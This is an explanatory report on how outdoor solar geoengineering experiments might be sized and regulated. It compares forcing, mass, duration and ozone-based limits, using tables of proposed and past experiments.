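# Scale and Impact Thresholds for Outdoor Climate Intervention Experiments

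## What outdoor experiments are and why their size became a question

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification (SRM), is a set of proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back to space. Scientists have studied it mainly with computer models. An outdoor experiment releases material into the atmosphere, or alters the atmosphere in some other way, to learn about reflecting sunlight.

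Few such experiments have happened. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* (2025), an overview from an information website, counts nine outdoor activities since 2008, only a few of which were clearly meant to advance the science or engineering of solar geoengineering. Between 2008 and 2010, a Russian team said it was interested in the stratosphere but released its particles in the lower atmosphere. E-PEACE, a 2011 study of clouds over the eastern Pacific, produced findings directly relevant to solar geoengineering, though its team never called the work that. The count will probably rise, since in May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for a programme that includes five more outdoor experiments.

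### The two main methods

Stratospheric aerosol injection would add reflective particles, or gases that form them, to the stratosphere, which begins roughly 8 km up at high latitudes and as much as 20 km up in the tropics. The usual candidate is sulphur dioxide (SO₂). The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) explains that the gas reacts in the stratosphere to form sulphuric acid, which condenses into tiny droplets that scatter sunlight. The droplets last a year or two, compared with days or weeks for particles lower in the atmosphere, so winds can spread them over large regions. They eventually fall out, so a lasting effect would require repeated injections.

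Large volcanic eruptions do much the same thing. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 10 to 15 million tonnes of SO₂ into the stratosphere, and by the middle of 1992 the Earth's average surface temperature had dropped by 0.3 to 0.5 °C. The cooling faded within a few years.

In marine cloud brightening, ships or other platforms would spray sea-salt particles into low ocean clouds, in roughly the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. Cloud water condenses on particles, so a cloud with more particles has more and smaller droplets and reflects more sunlight. Ship exhaust already has this effect, creating bright lines in satellite images known as ship tracks. Studies found about a quarter fewer ship tracks after a 2020 rule cut the sulphur allowed in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. However, clouds are hard to predict, and extra particles can darken them in some conditions. The Royal Society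 considers the climate effects of this method much less well understood than those of stratospheric injection.

### Radiative forcing

Radiative forcing puts both methods and the greenhouse effect they are meant to counter on the same scale. It is the change each causes in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing because they trap heat, while reflecting sunlight has a negative one.

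The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) puts the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases at 3.59 W/m² in 2025, relative to pre-industrial times. Carbon dioxide accounts for 2.37 W/m² of that. The total equals about 1.5% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so reflecting a small extra fraction could in principle offset a good deal of warming. The index leaves out the particles in ordinary air pollution, which already offset about a quarter of greenhouse warming unintentionally. Cleaner ship fuel removed some of that cooling, around 0.1 W/m² worldwide according to the studies the Royal Society reviewed.

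Figures like these are normally global annual means, which are averages over the Earth's whole surface and over a year. A strong effect on one patch of sea for one afternoon barely changes such an average.

### From grams to millions of tonnes

A full deployment would be more than ten billion times larger than the smallest stratospheric release. Several real projects fall between these extremes. SCoPEx, a balloon experiment that Harvard researchers first proposed in 2014, ended in 2024 without a release. In Alameda, California, a team led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier until the city council stopped the work in 2024. Talati's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) covers both. Reflective, an organisation that publishes a research roadmap for stratospheric injection, proposes a small test releasing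 SO₂ from an aircraft, and its *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* outlines a much larger test to follow.

| Release | Amount | Status or effect | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SATAN balloon flight, 2021–22 | about 400 g of SO₂ | carried out | SRM360 |
| SCoPEx | a few kg of calcium carbonate | cancelled | Talati |
| Alameda spraying | under 100 tons of sea salt a year | stopped early | Talati |
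| Small aircraft test | about 10 tonnes of SO₂ per release | proposed | Reflective |
| Large aircraft test | about 25,000 tonnes of SO₂ over a season | proposed | Reflective |
| Ruang eruption, 2024 | about 300,000 tonnes of SO₂ | no measurable effect on climate | Reflective |
| Deployment for 1 °C of cooling | about 10 million tonnes a year | hypothetical | Royal Society |
| Pinatubo eruption, 1991 | 10–15 million tonnes of SO₂ | cooling of 0.3–0.5 °C | Royal Society |

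The deployment figure comes from the Royal Society's estimate of 1,800 flights a day carrying 15 tonnes each, or 27,000 tonnes a day. The largest test on the list would release slightly less than that over a whole season. It would also be 2,500 times the size of the small aircraft test, though people call both experiments.

The masses of different substances can't be compared directly. A tonne of sea salt in the air near the ocean surface is gone within days or weeks, while the particles from a tonne of SO₂ in the stratosphere can reflect sunlight for a year or more.

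Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* estimates the cooling from the small aircraft test by scaling down from studies of far larger releases. At 0.1 °C per million tonnes, 10 tonnes would cause a millionth of a degree of global cooling, or a hundred-thousandth of a degree locally if the local effect is ten times the global one. Weather-station thermometers are accurate to about 0.3 °C. Linear scaling over that many orders of magnitude is crude, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the cooling would be too small to measure. The same calculation gives about 0.0025 °C for the 25,000-tonne test. That would also be too small to distinguish from natural climate variability, although satellites could track the particles for many months.

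### Why some scientists want to go outdoors

Volcanic eruptions are the best evidence that stratospheric injection would cool the planet, but they are a poor guide to the details. Even the amount of SO₂ Pinatubo released is uncertain. The Royal Society gives a range of 10 to 15 million tonnes, while Reflective uses around 20 million. An eruption also releases its SO₂ in a single pulse, mixed with ash and other gases. Steady injection would add material to existing particles, so they would grow larger, scatter sunlight less efficiently and fall out sooner. Because the oceans respond slowly, two years of cooling after an eruption also gives little information about the effects of fifty years of cooling.

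Models have to fill the gap, but a typical climate model divides the atmosphere into cells about 100 km wide. The plume behind an aircraft is far narrower, so modellers represent what happens inside it with simplified formulas. Opinions differ on how well this works. Reflective stresses that some models fail to reproduce the particles observed after Pinatubo, while the Royal Society finds that models capture the conversion of SO₂ into particles reasonably well and follow particle sizes with reasonable to high accuracy. Both judgements rest on volcanic clouds. No one has checked a model against SO₂ from an aircraft, and on that narrower point Reflective's case looks sound.

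Laboratories can isolate single steps in the process, but the steps depend on one another. Reflective lists seven: mixing of the gas in the aircraft's wake, its wider spread, oxidation to sulphuric acid, formation of new particles, condensation onto existing ones, collision and merging of particles, and reflection of light. It regards the first two and the formation of new particles as poorly understood. The first two set the concentrations on which all the later steps depend. Reflective's essay counts collision and merging among the well-understood steps, whereas its roadmap puts it among the uncertain ones. The roadmap also reports modelling in which a 10,000-fold uncertainty in the rate of new particle formation changed the number of climate-relevant particles only by a factor of two. A factor of two still matters a great deal when estimating how much material a given cooling would need.

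Some of this work can be done without releasing any material. Engineers already simulate aircraft wakes to study condensation trails, and Reflective is considering sending up pairs of balloons, cutting the tether between them at altitude and tracking how fast they drift apart. Other questions can be studied with very little material. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind SCoPEx, chose a balloon because, unlike an aircraft, it could disturb a small volume of stratospheric air and then monitor it for what the team hoped would be more than 24 hours.

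Marine cloud brightening is in a similar position but starts from weaker evidence. Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) argue that natural analogues have limited applicability to solar geoengineering, and that the accuracy of models is hard to judge without real-world observations. Ship tracks come mostly from sulphur pollution, while the proposals call for spraying sea salt. One recent field trial increased the number of particles at cloud-base height, but nobody has yet shown that such spraying changes the droplets or brightens the cloud.

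Some scientific questions, however, need larger experiments. Reflective's 10-tonne releases would allow two to four weeks of observation. By then much of the SO₂ would still be unreacted gas, and the particles would keep growing and spreading across a hemisphere for months. To follow them that long, researchers would need enough material to stand out from the sulphate already in the stratosphere, which is the basis for the figure of 25,000 tonnes. Reflective acknowledges that the aircraft and ground equipment for such a test would approach what deployment needs, and that a decision to go ahead would probably mean someone was seriously considering deployment.

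### Where "small" ends

Between 2009 and 2011, several expert groups wrote guidelines for geoengineering research, including the Oxford Principles and the report of a conference at Asilomar in California. They agreed that research was necessary, that it needed governance, and that scrutiny and control should increase with an experiment's scale and expected risk. None of the groups specified when an experiment stops being small. *Solar radiation management* (2011), the report of an international governance initiative, puts small field trials in one category and medium and large ones in another. Funding agencies and ministries can make little use of these labels until someone defines them with numbers.

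Without a size threshold, people argued about the whole field. Some campaign groups and a few scientists wanted strict control of all outdoor tests, or of all geoengineering research, however small. But a single aircraft flight, fish farm or sewage outfall can disturb the environment more than many of the proposed tests, so such rules would have had to regulate acts by their purpose. A researcher could then have escaped them by describing the purpose differently. Many others, mostly in private, thought ordinary scientific review and existing law were enough. This view relied on the public trusting scientists to police themselves, and on only scientists running tests.

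A 2012 project contradicted the second assumption. With money from a Haida village, its organisers spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 km² of ocean west of British Columbia. This kind of geoengineering, called ocean fertilisation, differs from reflecting sunlight. The iron feeds plankton, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow. The organisers hoped to revive salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. Because they expected a return, they did not need a scientific funder and so avoided the peer review that such funding requires. Their measurements and controls were inadequate. The Canadian authorities apparently did not know about the project, which violated no international law. Worldwide controversy followed, as did an attempt under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity to strengthen a 2010 decision against geoengineering.

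The 2012 Haida project was small by mass but enormous in area for a field trial. It spread about 10 kg of dust per square kilometre, and the whole cargo weighed no more than ten of Reflective's proposed small releases combined. At the time, there was no agreed way to measure an experiment's size and no agreed limit. A proposal in March 2013 offered both. It would allow research below a global annual-mean forcing of about 10⁻⁶ W/m² and impose a moratorium above about 10⁻² W/m².

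## What a limit should measure: forcing, mass, duration or chemical effect

*End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Parson and Keith, 2013) proposes two limits on the size of an experiment. It defines size as the strength of the experiment's effect on the energy balance, multiplied by the area affected and the duration. Spreading that product over the whole planet and a whole year gives a global annual mean change in the energy balance, the unit of both limits. A regulator could instead limit something simpler, such as the tonnes released, or something closer to a particular harm, such as the ozone lost. The choice matters because these measures rank the same experiments differently.

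### Averaging over the globe and the year

The conversion from a local effect to a global one is short:

global annual-mean forcing = local forcing × (area ÷ 5.1×10¹⁴ m²) × (duration ÷ one year)

Here 5.1×10¹⁴ m² is the Earth's surface area. Suppose a few ships brighten a patch of cloud 100 km by 100 km, so that it reflects an extra 10 W/m². The patch covers 10¹⁰ m², about one part in 51,000 of the Earth's surface, so the global average changes by about 2×10⁻⁴ W/m² while the effect lasts. If it lasts one day, the annual mean is about 5×10⁻⁷ W/m², or half the lower limit. If it lasts 90 days at the same intensity, the annual mean is about 5×10⁻⁵ W/m², roughly fifty times the lower limit.

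A patch of that size is realistic. The largest of the six stages of cloud-brightening tests outlined by Doherty and colleagues would cover about the same area, according to *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research*, a summary by SilverLining, which funds such work. The 10 W/m² also has to be an average over the whole patch and over day and night. A cloud that reflects an extra 20 W/m² for twelve hours of daylight and nothing extra after dark counts as 10 W/m².

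Forcing is a sensible measure for limiting harm to the global climate. Temperature responds approximately in proportion to it, according to Haywood, Tilmes and colleagues in *Stratospheric aerosol injection and its potential effect on the stratospheric ozone layer*, a chapter of the 2022 international assessment of ozone depletion. A regulator can also add up the forcing from separate experiments.

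Average forcing has a further advantage in the stratosphere, where winds make it impossible to keep a sulphate layer over one country. Nobody can predict exactly how large an area a plume will cover, but as a thin plume spreads, its local forcing falls, and area multiplied by local forcing stays roughly the same. This relationship is less reliable for clouds, because their response depends on how many particles reach each cubic centimetre of air. Spreading the same spray more thinly may therefore produce a quite different total effect.

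### What the average hides

The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight on average. Blocking all of that over one square kilometre for a year would produce a global annual mean forcing of about 5×10⁻⁷ W/m², which is below the lower limit. An experiment could reflect 120 W/m² for a month over an area the size of Spain and only just reach the upper limit. No one has proposed either experiment, but a limit on the global average would not by itself rule them out.

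Real proposals have the same problem in a milder form. In March 2014 a workshop at Harvard collected ideas for field experiments from leading researchers. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) lists the local forcing, area and duration of each proposed experiment, and adds a larger cloud test from earlier literature. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, using the top of each forcing range and counting all planned repeats.

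| Proposed test | Peak local forcing (W/m²) | Area (km²) | Total duration | Global annual mean (W/m²) | Local forcing × duration (W/m² × days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCoPEx balloon, early version | 0.1 | 10 | 4 weeks | 1.5×10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| Seeding of high ice clouds | 10 | 100 | 4 weeks | 1.5×10⁻⁷ | 280 |
| Cloud brightening from the coast | 5 | 100 | 8 weeks | 1.5×10⁻⁷ | 280 |
| Cloud brightening from one ship | 50 | 100 | 16 weeks | 3×10⁻⁶ | 5,600 |
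| Regional stratospheric sulphate test | 0.2 | 1 million | 6 months | 2×10⁻⁴ | 36 |
| Cloud brightening from several ships | 100 | 40,000 | 16 weeks | 2×10⁻³ | 11,200 |
| Global climate response test | 0.5 | whole Earth | 10 years | 0.5 in each year | 1,800 |

(Keith and colleagues also give each test's total energy, which is the same product before averaging. For the regional sulphate test and the several-ship test their printed energies are about four times and twice what their own inputs imply, so the table relies on the inputs.)

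The regional sulphate test is about 65 times larger than the one-ship test by global average forcing, but about 150 times smaller by local forcing multiplied by duration, which Keith and colleagues suggest as one plausible measure of local impact. On that local measure, the one-ship test also exceeds the ten-year global test. Using peak forcing somewhat exaggerates the one-ship test's score, since they expect the average forcing in cloud tests to be considerably lower than the peak. But even at 5 W/m², the bottom of the range, the one-ship test would score 560, compared with 36 for the sulphate test. Keith and colleagues conclude that no single metric captures the impact of all the experiments.

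A separate limit on local forcing seems worth having for cloud brightening but would add little for stratospheric tests. Near the sea surface, a local change in forcing quickly alters how air moves around and through the clouds. In the stratosphere, at the particle densities in question, such a change affects local air motion much less.

Local forcing is also hard to predict. The workshop estimated 5 to 50 W/m² for the one-ship test and 0.1 to 5 W/m² for the coastal tests, a fiftyfold range. Most of the proposed experiments also made no provision for measuring their effect on forcing and separating it from other causes. A regulator who set a limit in W/m² would therefore have to rely mostly on calculations rather than measurements to check compliance.

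Area is a rough guide to how many people, ecosystems and countries an experiment might affect, but not how strongly it might affect them. The 2012 Haida project covered exactly the same area as the cloud patch above, but only thinly. For a low-level spray, the team can estimate the area from wind forecasts. For a stratospheric release that lasts months, the affected area may be much of a hemisphere, at concentrations too low to matter.

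Duration matters separately because a marsh or fishery may tolerate one afternoon of reduced sunlight but suffer from a season of it. The team controls how long it sprays, so it knows the spraying time beforehand, but the effect can last longer. For stratospheric sulphate, a limit on flying time would leave out most of the exposure.

Annual averaging could also let researchers stay under a limit by splitting up a test. The 90-day cloud test is well over the lower limit, but 90 separately registered one-day tests would each be under it. Keith and colleagues sensibly multiply by the number of repeats, and any rule would have to do something similar. It would also need to ignore the sign of the forcing when adding up patches, because a test that brightened one bank of cloud and darkened the next could otherwise average out to zero.

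Two very large interventions with the same global mean effect could have very different regional consequences. The Royal Society finds that changes in regional temperature and rainfall would not be simply proportional to the global cooling, and that reflecting sunlight in only one hemisphere could cause large shifts in tropical rainfall. This is a reason for caution about using the global mean to limit the largest interventions, but not experiments as small as a single ship track, which will not shift a monsoon.

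### Converting forcing into tonnes

Mass is the easiest quantity to enforce, because an inspector can weigh the cargo before take-off. Estimating the climate effect from mass requires a conversion factor, and the published factors for sulphur dioxide vary widely.

Haywood and colleagues compare models that inject 20 million tonnes of SO₂ a year. For each million tonnes a year, the models give 0.09 to 0.26 W/m² of instantaneous forcing, which counts only the direct effect of the particles on radiation. Other simulations, which let the atmosphere and climate respond, give 0.04 to 0.1 W/m², partly because sulphate absorbs some heat and warms the stratosphere, which cancels part of the cooling. The two ranges come from different sets of models, so the difference in definition doesn't explain the whole gap. Parson and Keith wrote only of "radiative forcing", so anyone adopting their numbers would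 have to say which kind.

Dividing each limit by the factor gives the equivalent mass:

| Forcing per million tonnes of SO₂ a year (W/m²) | Mass at the lower limit, 10⁻⁶ W/m² | Mass at the upper limit, 10⁻² W/m² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 25 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes |
| 0.1 | 10 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| 0.2 | 5 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| 0.26 | 4 tonnes | 38,000 tonnes |
| 0.33 | 3 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |

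The highest figure, 0.33, comes from the most efficient model at a lower injection rate of 10 million tonnes a year. With a factor between 0.1 and 0.3, the lower limit corresponds to roughly 3 to 10 tonnes of SO₂ in a year and the upper limit to roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tonnes. Aircraft delivering SO₂ at the Royal Society's rate for 1 °C of cooling would reach the upper limit in one to four days.

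These factors describe continuous injection, but they also work as a first approximation for an experiment, which is usually a single release or a short series. With steady injection of one tonne a year, the amount aloft settles at roughly one tonne multiplied by the particles' lifetime in years. A single tonne released once reflects as much sunlight in total before it falls out as that settled amount reflects in a year. Some of that reflection happens after the first twelve months, so the first-year average will be a little lower.

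The regional sulphate test in the table provides a check. It would release 500 tonnes of sulphur, or 1,000 tonnes of SO₂, and its local forcing, area and duration work out to a global forcing of 2×10⁻⁴ W/m². That is 0.2 W/m² per million tonnes of SO₂, in the middle of the instantaneous range. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but the test's local forcing was a design estimate that nobody has measured. The units are also easy to confuse. Half the mass of SO₂ is oxygen, so a limit of 10 tonnes of sulphur would permit 20 tonnes of SO₂.

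A more serious problem is that the injections Haywood and colleagues compare are two million times larger than a 10-tonne experimental release. In all the models, smaller injections are more efficient per tonne because the particles stay smaller. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because very small particles scatter sunlight poorly, so the true factor for a small release could be above or below the published range.

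### Why the factor varies

Much of the variation comes from particle size. Sulphate scatters sunlight best when the droplets' effective radius, an average weighted towards the larger ones, is between 0.3 and 0.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Below 0.1 or above 1 micrometre, they scatter it poorly, and large droplets also absorb more of the Earth's heat and fall out sooner. In the most efficient model, raising the injection from 10 to 40 million tonnes a year cuts the forcing per million tonnes from 0.33 to 0.2 W/m². Injecting in short pulses keeps the particles smaller than continuous injection does and produces more forcing per tonne.

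Particle size can substantially change the mass needed for the same optical effect. In one simulation in *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025), smaller particles halved the sulphur needed for a layer that blocked the same amount of light. How a model represents particle growth matters even more. Haywood and colleagues cite a comparison within a single climate model in which a simpler scheme required about five times as much sulphur as a more detailed one for the same effect.

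Altitude affects how long particles stay up. In the tropics, injecting at about 25 km instead of 20 km raises the amount of sulphate aloft by 30 to 50%. The extra height does not always increase forcing. In one model forcing rises by about half, while in another it is no greater at the highest injection altitude than at the lowest. Outside the tropics, the benefit of height is even less consistent.

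Latitude matters because rising air near the equator lifts particles and carries them towards both poles, so they stay up longest and spread most widely. Particles released at high latitudes come down much sooner and mostly stay in one hemisphere, and in winter they have little sunlight to reflect. Season also matters, since releasing SO₂ where the sun is overhead may increase the forcing per tonne by 5 to 60%.

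A research team can state the altitude, latitude and date of a release in its permit application, and a regulator can adjust the permitted mass accordingly. Particle size is harder to account for because it depends on what happens in the plume. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* estimates that differences in particle size account for about 40% of the variance between models in cooling per tonne. Stratospheric circulation accounts for about 14%, and the rest reflects how sensitive each model's climate is. Reflective warns that these shares depend on several strong assumptions. It expects a successful programme of 10-tonne releases to remove about a quarter of the uncertainty in cooling per tonne, and repeated 25,000-tonne tests to remove up to two-thirds. Regulators setting a mass limit would therefore have to choose a value for cooling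 per tonne before the experiments that could narrow the uncertainty.

### One number for every substance

Unlike SO₂, solid particles need no chemical conversion, but they clump. In *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection*, Segev, Levine and colleagues (2026) blew silica spheres out of a nozzle and measured what emerged. With plain spheres 500 nanometres (half a micrometre) wide, only about 10% of the mass came out as particles smaller than a micrometre. A water-repellent coating raised that to about 50%, and coated spheres of 300 nanometres reached 85%. Most of the team works for Stardust Labs, which has an interest in the coating performing well, but the poor result for plain silica agrees with earlier laboratory attempts to disperse such powders.

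The number of useful particles in a tonne of silica could vary several-fold, depending on the coating and the nozzle. Clumps several micrometres across would trap more heat than the sunlight they reflect, and so would warm the planet slightly. A mass limit would not distinguish a tonne of well-dispersed particles from a tonne of clumps. It might even encourage experimenters to use plain powder, the worse choice, if it were cheaper.

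A regulator can choose a factor for SO₂ from a range of model results, even if that range is wide. When Haywood and colleagues reviewed the field, there was no comparable range for calcite, the form of calcium carbonate that the SCoPEx team later planned to release, because nobody had run comprehensive climate simulations with any material other than sulphate. Calcite should warm the stratosphere less than sulphate does, because it absorbs heat mostly at wavelengths where gases already absorb it. But calcite particles may pick up a coating of sulphuric acid over months in the stratosphere, which would change how they reflect light.

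The link between mass and effect is weaker still for sea salt. In *Marine cloud brightening*, Latham and colleagues (2012) point out that the number of particles able to form cloud droplets matters more than the amount of water sprayed. They modelled adding 1,000 salt particles per cubic centimetre, each weighing 10⁻¹⁹ kg. The cloud's reflectivity rose by 25 percentage points in clean air, 1.4 points in moderately polluted air and less than 0.1 points in dirty air. The effect differed by a factor of almost 400, although the mass of salt added per cubic centimetre was the same in all three cases. In the two polluted cases, small numbers of very large particles made the cloud darker.

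A mass limit borrowed from SO₂ would suit sea-salt spraying badly. Latham and colleagues aim for a sprayer that emits 10¹⁷ particles a second. At about 10⁻¹⁸ kg each, that is nearly 9 tonnes of salt a day, so one ship would reach a 10-tonne limit early on its second day. Yet even if its spray brightened clouds by 50 W/m² over 100 km² for a day, the global annual mean forcing would be only about 3×10⁻⁸ W/m², less than a thirtieth of the lower forcing limit. Salt would need its own limit, and probably also a local one in particles per cubic metre. Keith and colleagues note that even when researchers know how many particles a cloud test needs, the mass remains uncertain until they know what particle sizes the sprayer produces.

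### Ozone and toxicity

Even with these adjustments, forcing does not measure chemical harm. The particles affect ozone through reactions on their surfaces, and whether a given tonne raises or lowers ozone depends on where it is and the time of year. In the middle stratosphere, reactions on sulphate droplets convert nitrogen oxides that would otherwise destroy ozone into less reactive compounds, so ozone tends to rise. In the cold lower stratosphere near the poles, reactions on the droplets release chlorine from inactive compounds, and that chlorine destroys ozone once sunlight returns.

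In simulations of large deployments, ozone change can be far from proportional to forcing. Haywood and colleagues report that injecting enough to cool the planet by 0.5 °C between 2020 and 2040 would reduce October ozone over Antarctica by about 58 Dobson units. (A typical column of air contains about 300.) In the scenario with the most injection, the Antarctic loss then stays at around 55 units for the rest of the century, even though the injections keep growing, because the chlorine left over from banned chemicals is declining. Over the northern mid-latitudes in winter, ozone eventually increases. An annual global average of ozone change could therefore look harmless even if one region had a serious loss every spring. A global average of forcing has the same weakness.

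Injecting higher in the tropics can increase the cooling per tonne, but it may be a poor choice for ozone because it also has a larger effect on the nitrogen reactions. A limit on mass alone gives a team a reason to use the most reflective method available, whereas under a limit on forcing alone the team could release more of a less reflective substance, adding more surface for chemical reactions.

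The early SCoPEx design, intended to study chemical reactions, called for less than 1 kg of sulphur and less than 100 kg of water. Keith was already developing the experiment when he and Parson proposed a limit on forcing. The experiment's forcing would be only about 10⁻¹⁰ W/m², and that figure would be the same whether the released material was harmless to ozone or highly damaging to it.

A limit on ozone loss would measure the harm more directly, but it requires predicting the loss, and experiments with new materials are often meant to measure the reaction rates needed for that prediction. The area a test affects at least sets an upper bound on the loss. A test that destroyed all the ozone above 10 km² would remove about one fifty-millionth of the global total. This bound is much less useful for stratospheric tests whose material spreads widely before anyone can measure it, and a limit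 for those tests would have to rely on laboratory data and chemical models.

Toxicity is even less closely related to forcing. One of the workshop's ideas was a study of particles from volcanoes and aircraft, involving small amounts of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. The study was listed as having no forcing, so any forcing limit would allow it, whatever the quantity of gas. The ice-cloud test would have used 30 g of bismuth tri-iodide over 100 km². That amount may well be trivial, but the 280 in the last column of the table doesn't show whether it is. Health effects depend on the concentration people breathe or drink and on how poisonous the substance is. Where the material comes down can also matter. Even large sulphate deployments would add little to the deposits in regions that are already polluted, but they could significantly increase deposits in remote areas at high latitudes.

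Under Parson and Keith's proposal, experiments below the lower limit would still have to obey all applicable environmental, health and safety rules, and follow an agreed set of best-practice rules wherever they took place. The forcing limit would supplement those rules by covering climate effects they were not written to address.

Other proposals use more than one quantity. Morgan and Ricke (2010), in *Cooling the Earth Through Solar Radiation Management*, called for a set of limits within which small field studies could go ahead. Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, identified fourteen plausible kinds of experiment that differ in place, material and purpose as well as scale, and argued against sorting them only into small and large.

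In practice, a permit could state a mass limit for each substance and altitude, calculated from the forcing limit with a deliberately high conversion factor. For stratospheric SO₂, the highest factor above gives about 3 tonnes a year. New materials would need a separate chemical assessment before anyone calculated a mass limit.

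## The lower limit: experiments small enough to proceed

Morgan and Ricke expected that scientists would need "modest low-level" field tests within a few years of starting a research programme. The phrase was vague, so they made defining it one of the programme's first tasks. They suggested doing this with an "allowed zone", a set of joint limits on several quantities. Scientists could run any experiment inside the zone without formal international approval.

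### The allowed zone

The zone can be pictured as a region on a graph whose three axes are the change in average global forcing, how long that change lasts, and the change in the rate of ozone destruction. Each planned experiment is a point on the graph, and the team may go ahead if the point falls inside the region. Morgan and Ricke offered these axes only as an example and put no numbers on them. They left it to research to determine which quantities to limit, where to set the limits and what shape the zone should have.

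The zone would be a simple box if the three limits were independent, but its shape would be more complicated if one limit depended on another. Keith had suggested, for example, that engineers might make particles that orient and levitate themselves, perhaps staying above the ozone layer. Such particles could remain aloft far longer than ordinary ones, so even a harmless test with a tiny quantity might exceed a limit on duration. Morgan and Ricke would therefore extend the zone to allow longer durations for very small amounts.

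Parson and Keith's annual average handles duration less well because it does not restrict how many years a test may run. It reasonably treats a one-month test as equal to a twelve-month test at a twelfth of the strength, but a team could cause 9×10⁻⁷ W/m² every year for decades without reaching the lower limit. Parson and Keith's limit also has no counterpart to the ozone axis.

Once researchers had drafted a zone, an international scientific body would vet it informally. Morgan and Ricke mentioned the Royal Society, the InterAcademy Council (a group of the world's science academies) and the International Council for Science as candidates. Teams working inside the zone would have to announce their studies and publish all the results, and they would still need any permits their own country required. The further an experiment fell outside the zone, the more international vetting it would need.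 Governments might eventually write the boundary into a treaty, but Morgan and Ricke thought a hasty treaty could block the research or leave unforeseen gaps.

In 2013 Morgan, Paul Gottlieb and Robert Nordhaus developed the idea into a proposal for a voluntary code of research practice in *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers who followed the code would make their results public and could run experiments inside the zone without special oversight. They would also agree to run none outside it until a clear national and international governance framework existed. This was stricter than the 2010 version, which required only slightly more vetting for a test slightly outside the zone. The zone still had no numerical limits. Morgan and his colleagues suggested that the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, or the American Geophysical Union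 could bring people together to write the code.

They preferred a voluntary code for two reasons. Writing it would force researchers to settle awkward definitions before any regulator had to, and a clumsy American mandate might push the research abroad. Federal agencies could later make the code a condition of their grants, but that would give it some force only over scientists who need grants. It wouldn't have stopped the 2012 Haida project, which had no scientific funder.

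### A number and its conditions

That same spring, Parson and Keith concluded from the Haida project that governments must back the rules. They thought funding agencies and regulators could begin by coordinating informally, without new laws or treaties.

Experiments below the proposed lower limit, a global annual-mean forcing of about 10⁻⁶ W/m², could proceed under certain conditions. Each team would register its plans and goals publicly before starting, and would disclose its results fully and promptly. Existing environmental and safety rules would still apply, and common best-practice rules would stop teams from seeking out the country with the laxest regulation.

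The argument for letting such tests proceed builds on the case against regulating research by its purpose. Parson and Keith held that many useful tests disturb the environment less than a single aircraft flight. Only their purpose sets these tests apart, and heavy rules based on purpose are hard to enforce and encourage concealment. They concluded that tests below the limit should face only a modest extra burden, enough to earn public confidence. They offered this leniency in exchange for the moratorium on large tests.

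They presented the figure of 10⁻⁶ W/m² as an example and did not derive it. It is small compared with natural variation. According to Keith and colleagues, the sunlight that the Earth reflects varies by about 0.2 W/m² from year to year, which is 200,000 times the limit. But that comparison would justify a limit of 10⁻⁵ W/m² almost as well. Comparing the limit with the experiments that scientists want to do is more informative.

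### Which experiments would pass

Keith and colleagues organised a workshop at Harvard in 2014 because people arguing about field research seemed to have very different experiments in mind. Some critics assumed that any useful test would have substantial effects across borders, or that only full deployment would be a meaningful test. The organisers asked participants to propose experiments as if only the ordinary rules of atmospheric science applied, so the proposals show what researchers might want to do without a size limit. Other participants then criticised each proposal.

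The final list has nine entries. The last column below compares each one's global annual-mean forcing with the lower limit, counting all planned repeats. It uses the top of each forcing range, except for the two ship-based tests, where it gives the whole range.

| Proposed test | Material | Cost ($ million) | Forcing relative to the lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCoPEx balloon, early version | under 1 kg of sulphur, under 100 kg of water | 10 | 0.00015 times |
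| Seeding of high ice clouds | 30 g of bismuth tri-iodide | 0.5 | 0.15 times |
| Cloud brightening from the coast | sea salt, mass uncertain | 1 | 0.15 times |
| Balloon delivery system | 1 kg of water | 0.5 | no forcing |
| Study of volcanic and similar particles | small amounts of sulphur gases and silica | 2 | none listed |
| Cloud brightening from one ship | sea salt, mass uncertain | 2 | 0.3 to 3 times |
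| Regional stratospheric sulphate test | 500 tonnes of sulphur | 100 | 200 times |
| Cloud brightening from several ships | sea salt, mass uncertain | 10 | 1,200 to 2,400 times |
| Global climate response test | 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year | over 1,000 | 500,000 times |

Three of the nine tests have a forcing clearly below the limit, and two more have no listed forcing. Three are far above the limit. The one-ship cloud test could fall above or below it. The test stays below the limit if the extra reflection averages less than about 17 W/m² over the 100 km² patch and the full 16 weeks. That is plausible, since the average should be well below the 50 W/m² peak. Each of the four planned runs would pass if counted separately, even at 50 W/m², so the result may depend on whether the regulator adds the runs together.

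The limit separates process studies from scaling tests fairly well. Process studies examine one step, such as how particles grow or how they affect ozone chemistry, and all of them fall below the limit or close to it. Scaling tests check whether models that work at one size still work at a larger one. They exceed the limit by a factor of at least 200, except for the one-ship test, which is partly a process study. The six tests at the top of the table would together cost about $16 million, compared with more than $1.1 billion for the other three.

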